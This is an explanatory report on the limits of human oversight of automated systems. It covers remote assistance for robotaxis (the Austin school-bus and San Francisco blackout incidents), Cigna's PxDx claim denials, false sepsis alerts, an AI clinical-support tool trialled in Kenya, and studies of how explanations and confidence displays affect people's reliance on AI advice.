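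Companies give their remote staff different powers. At May Mobility, agents can approve a manoeuvre the car proposes that falls outside its pre-approved behaviour. Tesla's staff can take control and drive the car at up to 10 miles per hour (16 km/h), according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on an inquiry into seven companies. At Waymo, only a US-based team that handles crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped car (The Star, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026).

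Agents can also help after something goes wrong. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The child reported minor injuries.

An agent who answers a request is in the loop only for that decision, and nobody outside the car watches the rest of the trip. Because each request prompts the agent to act, the agent avoids the long, uneventful monitoring that drivers of Level 2 cars fail at. But this protects only against problems that the software flags. Mondaq (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA told developers it had documented driverless cars driving into active emergency scenes and failing to recognise flashing lights, flares and smoke.

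### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, and state law required approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what happened next. The NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause.

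An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the next lane. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo and the car behind it then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, without a crash.

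The car had correctly stopped, but a person's wrong "No" led it to drive past children who were boarding a bus. A wrong "Yes" would have been much less serious, because it would only have kept an empty car waiting a little longer.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". That is plausible if an agent suggests a path through a parked lorry, because the car can detect the lorry. It is much less plausible when the agent is supplying a fact that the car couldn't establish. If the car can't detect whether a bus's signals are on, it has little basis for rejecting an agent's answer that they are off. Its designers could instead make it stay put until it has stronger evidence than one person's word.

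The preliminary findings don't explain the agent's mistake. Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence, which seems unlikely because the agent worked in Michigan and the Waymo agents who need only a local licence work overseas. The office also asks whether a slow connection showed the agent an outdated picture. That seems unlikely too, because the delay between a car and Waymo's American centres is typically about 0.15 seconds each way, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove off. The delay could still have been unusually long, or the agent may have had a poor view of the bus or judged the scene too hastily.

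By late January, Waymo had already received at least two dozen violations in Austin for passing stopped school buses, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, but Waymo refused. The company updated its software in November 2025 and issued a recall covering 3,067 cars in December. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the NTSB is also examining an incident on 25 March 2026.

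In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing it (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had considerably improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

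Waymo also says that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers, who used to commit more than 10,000 violations a year in the Austin district. The district reports that it has since reduced that number. These counts can't settle the comparison without figures for how many buses each group encountered. But the company has a point about ordinary drivers, since the other five vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were passenger cars that did so without remote guidance.

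### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation first. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

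Fortune reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. City officials told a hearing in March 2026 that at least three Waymo cars had got in the way of emergency services, according to a summary by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

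People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and the city's first responders dealt with at least two of those cars. Waymo was also slow to respond to the emergency services, taking almost an hour in one case. SFCTA reports that over 1,500 cars stalled, which is hard to reconcile with Fortune's report that Waymo operated hundreds of cars in the city.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a failure of the cars' software. Waymo suspended service that evening, but he thought it should have done so as soon as the trouble began.

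Just after the blackout, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested several possible causes. The outage might have cut the cars' wireless connection, or the cars might have rejected everything the agents proposed. He also suspected a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which can cause longer delays than a shortage of agents alone. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents may have needed to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case. Waymo's later statement about a backlog fits this last explanation best, although it doesn't describe how the company ordered the requests.

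Waymo apologised at the hearing and said it had adjusted the driving software, trained the people who answer its emergency hotline, and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. It had already begun to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark intersections "more decisively".

Cars that cross more decisively will presumably send fewer requests, which should shorten the queue. But they will also cross some intersections without first asking an agent to confirm, a check that Waymo describes as a precaution from its early days. Dropping it could be dangerous if agents often told the cars to wait, but would matter little if they nearly always told them to go ahead.

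### How a backlog builds up

Companies do not disclose how often their cars ask for help, so the request rates and answer times in this example are hypothetical. Only the numbers of cars (3,000) and agents (70) come from Waymo.

If each car sends one request an hour and an agent needs 30 seconds to handle it, the fleet creates 3,000 requests an hour. That is 25 hours of work, which keeps 25 agents busy on average. All 70 agents could handle 8,400 requests an hour. The table shows what happens as the rate rises, assuming requests arrive evenly and agents take them in order.

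| Requests per car per hour | Requests from the fleet | Still waiting after an hour | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 6,000 | 0 | None |
| 3 | 9,000 | 600 | 4 minutes |
| 4 | 12,000 | 3,600 | 26 minutes |
| 5 | 15,000 | 6,600 | 47 minutes |

The agents can keep up until the rate reaches 2.8 requests per car per hour. Above that, the queue grows for as long as the surge lasts. At four requests per car per hour, a request made at the end of the second hour would wait 51 minutes for an agent. If the rate fell back to normal after one hour, the agents would need another 40 minutes to clear the queue. In reality, stranded cars would probably block others and generate further requests.

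On an ordinary day, cars need help for unrelated reasons, so busy moments in one place offset quiet ones elsewhere. If 25 agents were busy on average, the number busy at any moment would have a standard deviation of about 5, the square root of the average. A margin of three standard deviations would require 40 agents per shift, so 70 would seem more than enough.

In a blackout, many cars run into trouble at once for the same reason, so demand for help no longer evens out across the fleet. The company could learn very little from years of records from ordinary days about how many agents it needs for such an event.

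Growth can make this worse. Claims Journal has noted reports that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 cars. At one request per car per hour, they would keep an average of 167 agents busy, with a standard deviation of 13. The same margin would then require about 206 agents. That is 23% above the average, compared with 60% for the smaller fleet, because random variation is proportionally smaller in a large fleet. A company that staffed its centres this way would save money on normal days, but a 25% rise in requests would overwhelm it.

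A blackout in one city can delay help for cars in other cities. If 800 cars in the affected city each requested help ten times an hour and the other 2,200 cars in the fleet each requested it once, agents would receive 10,200 requests an hour. After an hour, a car in a city with no blackout would wait about 13 minutes too, unless the company gave it priority or reserved some agents for it.

Hiring enough agents for the worst possible hour would leave most of them idle nearly all the time, so it also matters what a car does while it waits for one. Gerardo Interiano of Aurora (2026) told Markey in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the company's driverless lorries are designed to remain safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. A 26-minute wait does little harm at the side of the road but a great deal if the car is blocking a fire engine. Smith says that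 if a system simply pauses in a lane of traffic where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4.

### What the companies told Senator Markey

Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox in February 2026. His office's report covers how quickly their cars can communicate with remote staff, who those staff are, and how often they are needed.

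The table gives the one-way delays that the companies reported, in milliseconds. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 | – |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 from car to agent, 80 back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 50 km/h travels about four metres in that time. The delay matters much less when remote staff are assisting a stopped car than when they are steering a moving one, and the office acknowledges that no research has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

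A car usually waits longer for a person to respond than for its request to reach the remote centre. Markey had asked how long a car waits after a request before a human begins to deal with it, but the figures in the table mostly cover only the connection delay. During the San Francisco blackout, a request could have reached Waymo's centre in a fraction of a second and then sat in a queue, which a limit on network delay would not have prevented.

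Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote agents overseas, and it requires those agents to hold a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office considers this an unprecedented safety risk, because traffic rules differ between countries. Waymo says it checks all agents' driving records and criminal histories, tests them for drugs, and assesses their colour vision and spatial recognition. None of these checks would show whether an agent knows when a driver in Texas must stop for a school bus. A test on the traffic rules in the places where the cars operate would address the concern more directly than a licence from any one American state.

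Working hours could also matter. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, day or night, for three or four days in a row. Interiano says they take breaks away from their desks and are trained to manage fatigue, and that Aurora limits their use of personal devices where they work. Answering occasional questions is less monotonous than watching a screen for rare signals, but 12 hours is still a long time to stay ready to answer.

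None of the seven companies would disclose how often remote staff intervene. In its reply to Markey, May Mobility argued that the rate changes constantly as its technology improves, and that comparisons between companies could mislead because there is no standard way to count interventions. This is a reasonable objection to ranking companies by the rate. A car designed to request help in any uncertain situation may be safer than one that seldom does. But a regulator needs the rate, especially during past surges, to judge whether a company has enough agents, and companies could provide it confidentially.

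San Francisco's supervisors met the same reluctance at their hearing in March. Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, although two weeks earlier it had published worldwide totals for both. It also would not say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would increase its capacity to respond.

### What crash rates leave out

Companies can reply that the cars are safe overall, whatever the faults of remote assistance. Waymo says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its data show its cars already make roads safer. Recent independent findings from the IIHS give this claim some support, but PhillyVoice's *Waymo won't offer a timeline on when it will go fully driverless* (2026), which mentions them, adds that the research is still limited and lacks standard methods. The number of crashes involving Waymo cars has risen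 every year in Los Angeles County, but the fleet there has also grown, so the increase doesn't mean that each car has become more dangerous.

If driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers, that is a strong reason to allow them even with imperfect remote staff. But a crash rate measures the software and the staff together, so it can't show how many crashes the staff prevent or cause. It also leaves out much of the harm in this section because it doesn't count incidents without a collision, such as the Austin car passing the school bus or a robotaxi holding up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

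### Federal action since July 2026

Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance and asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' practices. NHTSA has since taken several related steps but has not yet set a binding standard.

In its 8 July letter to developers, NHTSA described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. It called the developers to meetings to propose solutions and threatened enforcement against those that failed to act, but set no performance standard.

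On 30 July NHTSA announced that it was updating its technical guidance on automated vehicles for the first time since 2017. The topics include remote assistance, emergency responders and what cars do after a crash, according to a law firm's summary (Hunton, 2026). NHTSA also announced a three-year, $5 million partnership to gather data for the first performance standards for these vehicles. The same package allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years, so the fleet that needs remote help may grow well before the standards exist.

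NHTSA asked for public comments, and NACTO, an association of city transport officials, responded with recommendations in *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026). In September the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent body, published a national strategy that creates no binding obligations, according to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA then scheduled a workshop for 1–2 December that would cover the status of its guidance, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026).

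Recalls have so far had more immediate effects on the cars. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its robotaxis over their handling of closed motorway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic. Mack Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California had just banned the cars from its motorways, partly because one had tried to drive past a police car that was weaving across the lanes to hold back traffic. Waymo then suspended motorway driving nationwide. A remote agent could probably have recognised the police manoeuvre, but could have helped only if the car had sent a request in time.

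Two proposals in Congress would go further. Markey plans a bill with standards for where remote staff work, how quickly they can communicate with cars, what qualifications they need, and what companies must report, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). Representative Kevin Mullin of California has introduced a bill that would require companies to run a 24-hour hotline for emergency services, with a 30-second response standard. Officials could also order cars to avoid an emergency area, and companies would have two minutes to comply.

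Mullin's bill addresses the San Francisco failure more directly than a limit on network delay would, because it sets a deadline for the company's response. But the hotline standard would cover only calls from emergency services, not requests from the cars. A company could meet the standard by reserving staff for the hotline while thousands of cars waited for an answer. The order to avoid an area would at least keep other cars from joining them.

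## What happens when overseers lack time, training or institutional support?

A shortage of overseers is easier to miss in healthcare than in a driverless fleet. When a fleet's remote staff fall behind, other drivers can see the cars stopped in the road. In healthcare, an overseer with too many cases can get through them all by checking each one less carefully.

### A second per claim

American health insurers can refuse to pay for a test they consider medically unnecessary, but many states require a company doctor to review the claim first. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the largest insurers, had made this review almost instant. Its PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system compares claims with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for each diagnosis and sends mismatches to a doctor for denial. Former employees said doctors signed these denials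 in batches without opening the patient's file.

PxDx is a simple matching program, far cruder than the AI systems in hospitals, but the doctors had the same oversight role as a radiologist who signs a report. Internal records showed that the doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or 100 hours of work in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Even if she had spent 130 hours a month on nothing else, she would have had less than eight seconds for each.

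One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, is a physician, and the test confirmed that he had a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal PxDx denials, so most mistakes would never have been discovered.

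Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews happen after treatment, so nobody goes without care. It denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. Alan Muney, the former executive who led the development of PxDx, said the system identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that reviewing each one by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

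### How many reviewers would real review need?

An organisation can estimate the staff it needs before it promises human review:

Reviewers needed = cases × minutes per case / (60 × hours each reviewer has for review)

Cigna's doctors denied about 150,000 PxDx claims a month. The table assumes that each doctor has 130 hours a month for review.

| Time per claim | Hours of review a month | Full-time doctors needed |
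|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 50 | 0.4 |
| 1 minute | 2,500 | 19 |
| 5 minutes | 12,500 | 96 |
| 10 minutes | 25,000 | 192 |

These are minimums, since they assume that claims arrive evenly and nobody is ever ill.

Cost helps explain why Cigna didn't do this. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which a nurse screens and a doctor reviews, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. On those figures, reviewing these denials properly would have cost more than they saved.

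Until then, Cigna had paid for all of these nerve tests without review, which also saved the doctors time. The change shifted the cost of any mistakes from the insurer to patients. More time alone would not have fixed the problem, because the doctors also needed to see the patients' records.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. Cigna called the suit baseless and said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx (Hilton, *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*). In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims but let the case proceed (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025). He also accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper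 claim denial lawsuit*).

By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained, and both sides were still questioning witnesses. Their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) gives a trial date of 30 November 2027 and mentions a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut. The California court has not yet decided whether this kind of review is lawful.

### Why most sepsis alerts are false

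Overseers who have time for each alert can still stop taking alerts seriously. Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond slowly, or not at all, after many false alarms. It is a particular danger with rare conditions, because most alerts for them will be false even if the system is fairly accurate.

Let p be the share of patients who have the condition, s the share of those patients whom the system flags, and q the share of all other patients whom it wrongly flags. Then:

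Share of alerts that are false = q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + s·p]

About 88% of the original Epic Sepsis Model's alerts were false in the 2021 outside evaluation, largely because few patients had sepsis. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, the model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of those without it. These three percentages imply that about 6.6% of patients had sepsis. Out of 1,000 patients, the model would therefore correctly flag 22 of the 66 with sepsis and wrongly flag 159 of the 934 without it.

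If only 2% of patients had sepsis, 96% of the alerts would be false. Even if the model caught every case, 89% of its alerts would be false unless it also flagged fewer patients without sepsis.

A nurse who dismissed every alert from the original model would have been right almost nine times out of ten. Checking eight patients to find one with sepsis could still be well worth the time, because sepsis can be fatal. But the software recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so the same patient can set off many alerts. Staff may also have recognised the sepsis already, in which case even a correct alert adds no new information.

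Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, with the alert threshold at each site set so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged went on to have sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version at the same catch rate. The new version is better, but at least 74% of the patients it flagged at each site did not go on to have sepsis.

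The burden looks heavier when every score above the threshold counts as an alert. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within the next 12 hours, which would take roughly two to three hours at five minutes an alert. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of those that remained were still false.

Alerts may save lives when staff respond to them. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* also describes a study of another sepsis system, TREWS, at five hospitals. Among patients with sepsis, death rates were 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for other differences. But response times were not randomised, so the patients who got a fast response may have differed in ways the adjustment missed.

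### Hospitals that can't test their own tools

The new Epic model also performed differently across hospital systems. The University of Michigan had to set the threshold at a score of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases, and a nurse on the ward would have had no way of knowing. Only the institution can find this out, by testing the model on its own patients.

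Developers' own figures are not a reliable substitute. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's models were generally less accurate in outside tests than in the company's. Epic's new sepsis model is an exception so far, since it performed about as well in Wong and colleagues' study as in Epic's own tests. But all four health systems in that study had first tuned the model to their own patients, and the results may not hold for a hospital that skips this step.

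In a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals, about 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to a University of Minnesota research brief. This implies that about a quarter of the surveyed hospitals were using models they had not tested for accuracy.

Figures for 2024 are higher. HIT Consultant's *71% of Hospitals Now Use Predictive AI, But a Digital Divide Remains* reports that 82% of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and 74% for bias. Some of the rise may be real, but the two analyses may also have counted evaluations differently. Both relied on hospitals' own reports, and an "evaluation" could be anything from a careful study to a quick look at a few results.

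Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had higher profit margins, belonged to larger systems or had built their own models. A hospital that buys a model because it has no data scientists will also have nobody to check whether the model works there. Independent hospitals often avoid this problem by not using predictive AI. In 2024, 37% of them used it, compared with 86% of hospitals in larger systems.

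Even with enough money and expertise, a small hospital may have too few patients to measure precisely how many sepsis cases a model catches. Suppose it treats 1,000 people a year and 3.3% develop sepsis, the average rate in Wong and colleagues' study. If the model catches 20 of those 33 cases, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 77%. A hospital with 30,000 patients could measure the rate to within about three percentage points. The small hospital would need to collect data for several years or pool data with other hospitals.

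Clinical AI needs oversight after launch as well as testing before it, because patients and working practices change. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use found none describing a formal system for continuing clinician oversight. Nearly all of the projects had involved doctors during development and testing.

Yesil goes too far in concluding that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live". His article doesn't name the review, so readers can't check how it chose the 12 studies or what it counted as formal oversight. A study may also fail to mention a monitoring system that the hospital has. Even in a hospital without one, doctors may still be overriding the software for individual patients, though the hospital would lack a way to notice that the same mistake keeps happening.

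### An AI that checks clinicians in Nairobi

Clinicians often lack time, training and institutional support in clinics with few doctors. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Clinical officers, who study for three years and complete a one-year internship, provide much of Kenya's primary care. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult.

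Njeri works for Penda Health, a private network of clinics that uses a tool called AI Consult. As the clinician fills in the patient's record, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews it in the background. A green tick means the model found no problems, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. She must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but she can leave her decision unchanged. Njeri credits a yellow alert with prompting her to listen to the heart of a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect.

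This reverses the usual order, because the clinician decides first and the AI then checks her decision. She still oversees the AI, since she must judge whether each alert is right.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had the AI tool with 49 who did not. Penda randomly chose which clinicians got the tool within each of 15 clinics, and the two groups together handled 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

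After a one-month introduction, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Judging from the published figures, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. These totals include any errors that the AI caused, so on this measure it prevented more errors than it caused.

OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Several of its staff are co-authors. The random assignment and blinded ratings offer some protection against bias. The physicians saw only the notes, so if the AI prompted clinicians to write more complete ones, their care could look better than it was. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

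### Why the tool needed institutional support

In the first weeks, clinicians with AI Consult ended 35% to 40% of visits with an unresolved red alert, about the same as clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then appointed experienced users to coach their colleagues, tracked how each clinician responded and told clinicians how they ranked. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among the others.

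The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% afterwards. Coaching may not explain all of this improvement, because Penda also made the tool faster during that month and clinicians were gaining experience with it. But a clinic that only installed the software might well see little benefit.

Penda's ranking counts it as a failure when a clinician rightly rejects an alert, so it could push clinicians to accept bad advice. The table shows how often the physicians found an error in a part of the visit, grouped by the last colour the AI gave that part.

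| AI's final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The colours were informative, but physicians found no error in more than half of the diagnoses left in red, and they found errors in a third of the treatment plans with a green tick. A clinician who takes a green tick to mean the plan is right could miss those errors.

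### Did patients get better?

Korom and colleagues found no significant difference in how patients felt eight days later, although about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. A trial designed mainly to measure patient outcomes began at Penda in April 2025 and had follow-up data for nearly everyone. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports this trial, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. The paper's co-authors included some Penda staff but nobody from OpenAI.

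Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore doesn't show that patients benefited. A large benefit is unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a small one because treatment rarely failed. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

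Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed 20% of the alerts fully and 57% partly, and ignored 23%. The experts thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28% of cases. Since nearly all the advice was good, the main problem was probably that clinicians used it too little. Unlike the earlier study, this trial added no incentives to use the tool.

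These totals don't show whether clinicians could recognise the 42 unsafe or inappropriate alerts. If they had responded to these alerts as they did to alerts in general, they would have followed about 32 of them at least in part.

### Is AI most useful where expertise is scarce?

Clinicians with less training make more mistakes that an AI could prevent, but they are also less able to recognise the AI's mistakes. Suppose that, across 1,000 hypothetical visits, the AI flags half of all clinician errors and clinicians correct 80% of those it flags. This corrects 40% of all errors, so less trained clinicians, who make more errors, have more of them corrected. The AI also gives harmful advice in 20 visits. Expert clinicians follow that advice in 10 of them, while less trained clinicians follow it in all 20.

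| | Expert clinicians | Less trained clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without AI | 100 | 400 |
| Errors corrected thanks to AI | 40 | 160 |
| Errors caused by AI | 10 | 20 |
| Net reduction in errors | 30 | 140 |

The AI causes twice as many errors among the less trained clinicians, but it still helps their patients far more overall. It would do these patients more harm than good only if the errors it caused were, on average, more than eight times as harmful as those it prevented, or if it gave harmful advice much more often.

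The second possibility is a serious concern in poorer countries. Agweyu and colleagues note that language models learn mostly from data that reflect rich countries' health systems, so they may misjudge which diseases are common elsewhere or recommend tests that a clinic can't do. Penda reduced this risk by giving the model Kenyan guidelines and adjusting its alerts after complaints from clinicians. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon and AI researcher at Kenyatta National Hospital who did not work on the trial, told Michigan Public that even approved AI can cause harm, "so oversight has to stay active".

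Penda is better equipped for that than most clinics with few specialists. It had electronic records, an IT department and a quality team that could monitor more than 8,000 AI responses a day. Agweyu and colleagues think Penda's relatively high standards left less room for the AI to improve care, so the benefit could be larger in a rural public clinic. But that clinic would probably have nobody to notice if the alerts were wrong.

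## Which measures make oversight more effective?

Penda's coaching got clinicians to act on more of the AI's alerts, most of which were sound. Where an AI's advice is less reliable, a useful measure has to help people tell good advice from bad. Some popular measures only make people more trusting or more suspicious of the AI's advice in general.

### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

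Developers often add an explanation to an AI's answer so that the overseer can check the reasoning. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with 308 American adults, who each answered eight hard factual questions with help from an invented AI called Theta. Theta was right half the time, though participants didn't know this. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

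Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer gave the right one. The catch rates and false override rates therefore follow directly from the results.

| What came with the answer | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% |
| Explanation | 17% | 22% |
| Sources | 32% | 27% |
| Explanation and sources | 23% | 20% |

Explanations made participants accept more of Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Without sources, participants rated the justification 5.5 out of 7 on average for both right and wrong answers. A language model can argue fluently for either side, and the researchers had obtained the explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why those answers were correct.

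An explanation did help when it exposed the error. In one case, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that work out to about half. Participants caught 30% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 17% of those with consistent explanations.

Sources improved both rates, but when answers had no explanation, participants spent about 83 seconds on a wrong answer with sources and 53 seconds on one without. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When people opened one for a wrong answer, they got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they didn't. Most people get these questions wrong unaided, so a professional working in her own field would probably catch more wrong answers.

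Explanations did little to protect clinicians from the errors of a systematically biased AI in a study led by Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan. The AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by over 11 percentage points, and by about 9 points when it explained its output, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

The form of an AI's explanation may affect how well people oversee it. In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning raised physicians' accuracy by about 12 points over having no AI. Its standard output raised accuracy by 5 points and a list of possible diagnoses by 2.5, but neither result was clearly different from having no AI. Physicians may find separate steps easier to check than a bare conclusion. But the overall gain doesn't show that they caught more errors, because step-by-step reasoning could also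 have made GPT-4's right answers more persuasive.

### Displayed confidence has to match real accuracy

An overseer can use an AI's confidence figures to decide which cases to spend more time on. This works only if the AI is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is right in about 70% of the cases for which it displays 70% confidence.

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when an AI's displayed confidence doesn't match its accuracy. In the study, 126 people tried to identify cities from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average displayed confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

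The AI's help raised participants' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points with the accurate display, 7.2 points with the overconfident display and 6.5 points with the underconfident display. With the overconfident display, the rate at which participants followed wrong advice rose from 28% to 41%, and only 26% of that group noticed that the figures were too high. The gain was smaller with the underconfident display because participants rejected more good advice.

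Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 126 new participants, told them whether the AI's confidence was too high or too low, and gave them feedback on each practice task. This time 74% of the group using the overconfident AI recognised the problem, and the group followed wrong advice less often. But they lost trust in the AI's answers and rejected more of the right ones, so their results did not significantly improve. A hospital that finds its software overconfident would do better to correct the confidence figures than to warn staff about them.

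Even a well-calibrated display of the AI's confidence can't correct an overseer's misplaced confidence in her own judgment. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), showing people the AI's confidence reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. When both the person's and the AI's confidence was misplaced, people rarely reached the right decision.

Hospitals should be careful about treating higher trust or faster review as proof that displaying an AI's uncertainty improves oversight. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians checked an AI's outlines on spine scans. When they could see where the AI was uncertain, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. That could be a real improvement, but physicians who had stopped checking carefully would also be faster and more trusting.

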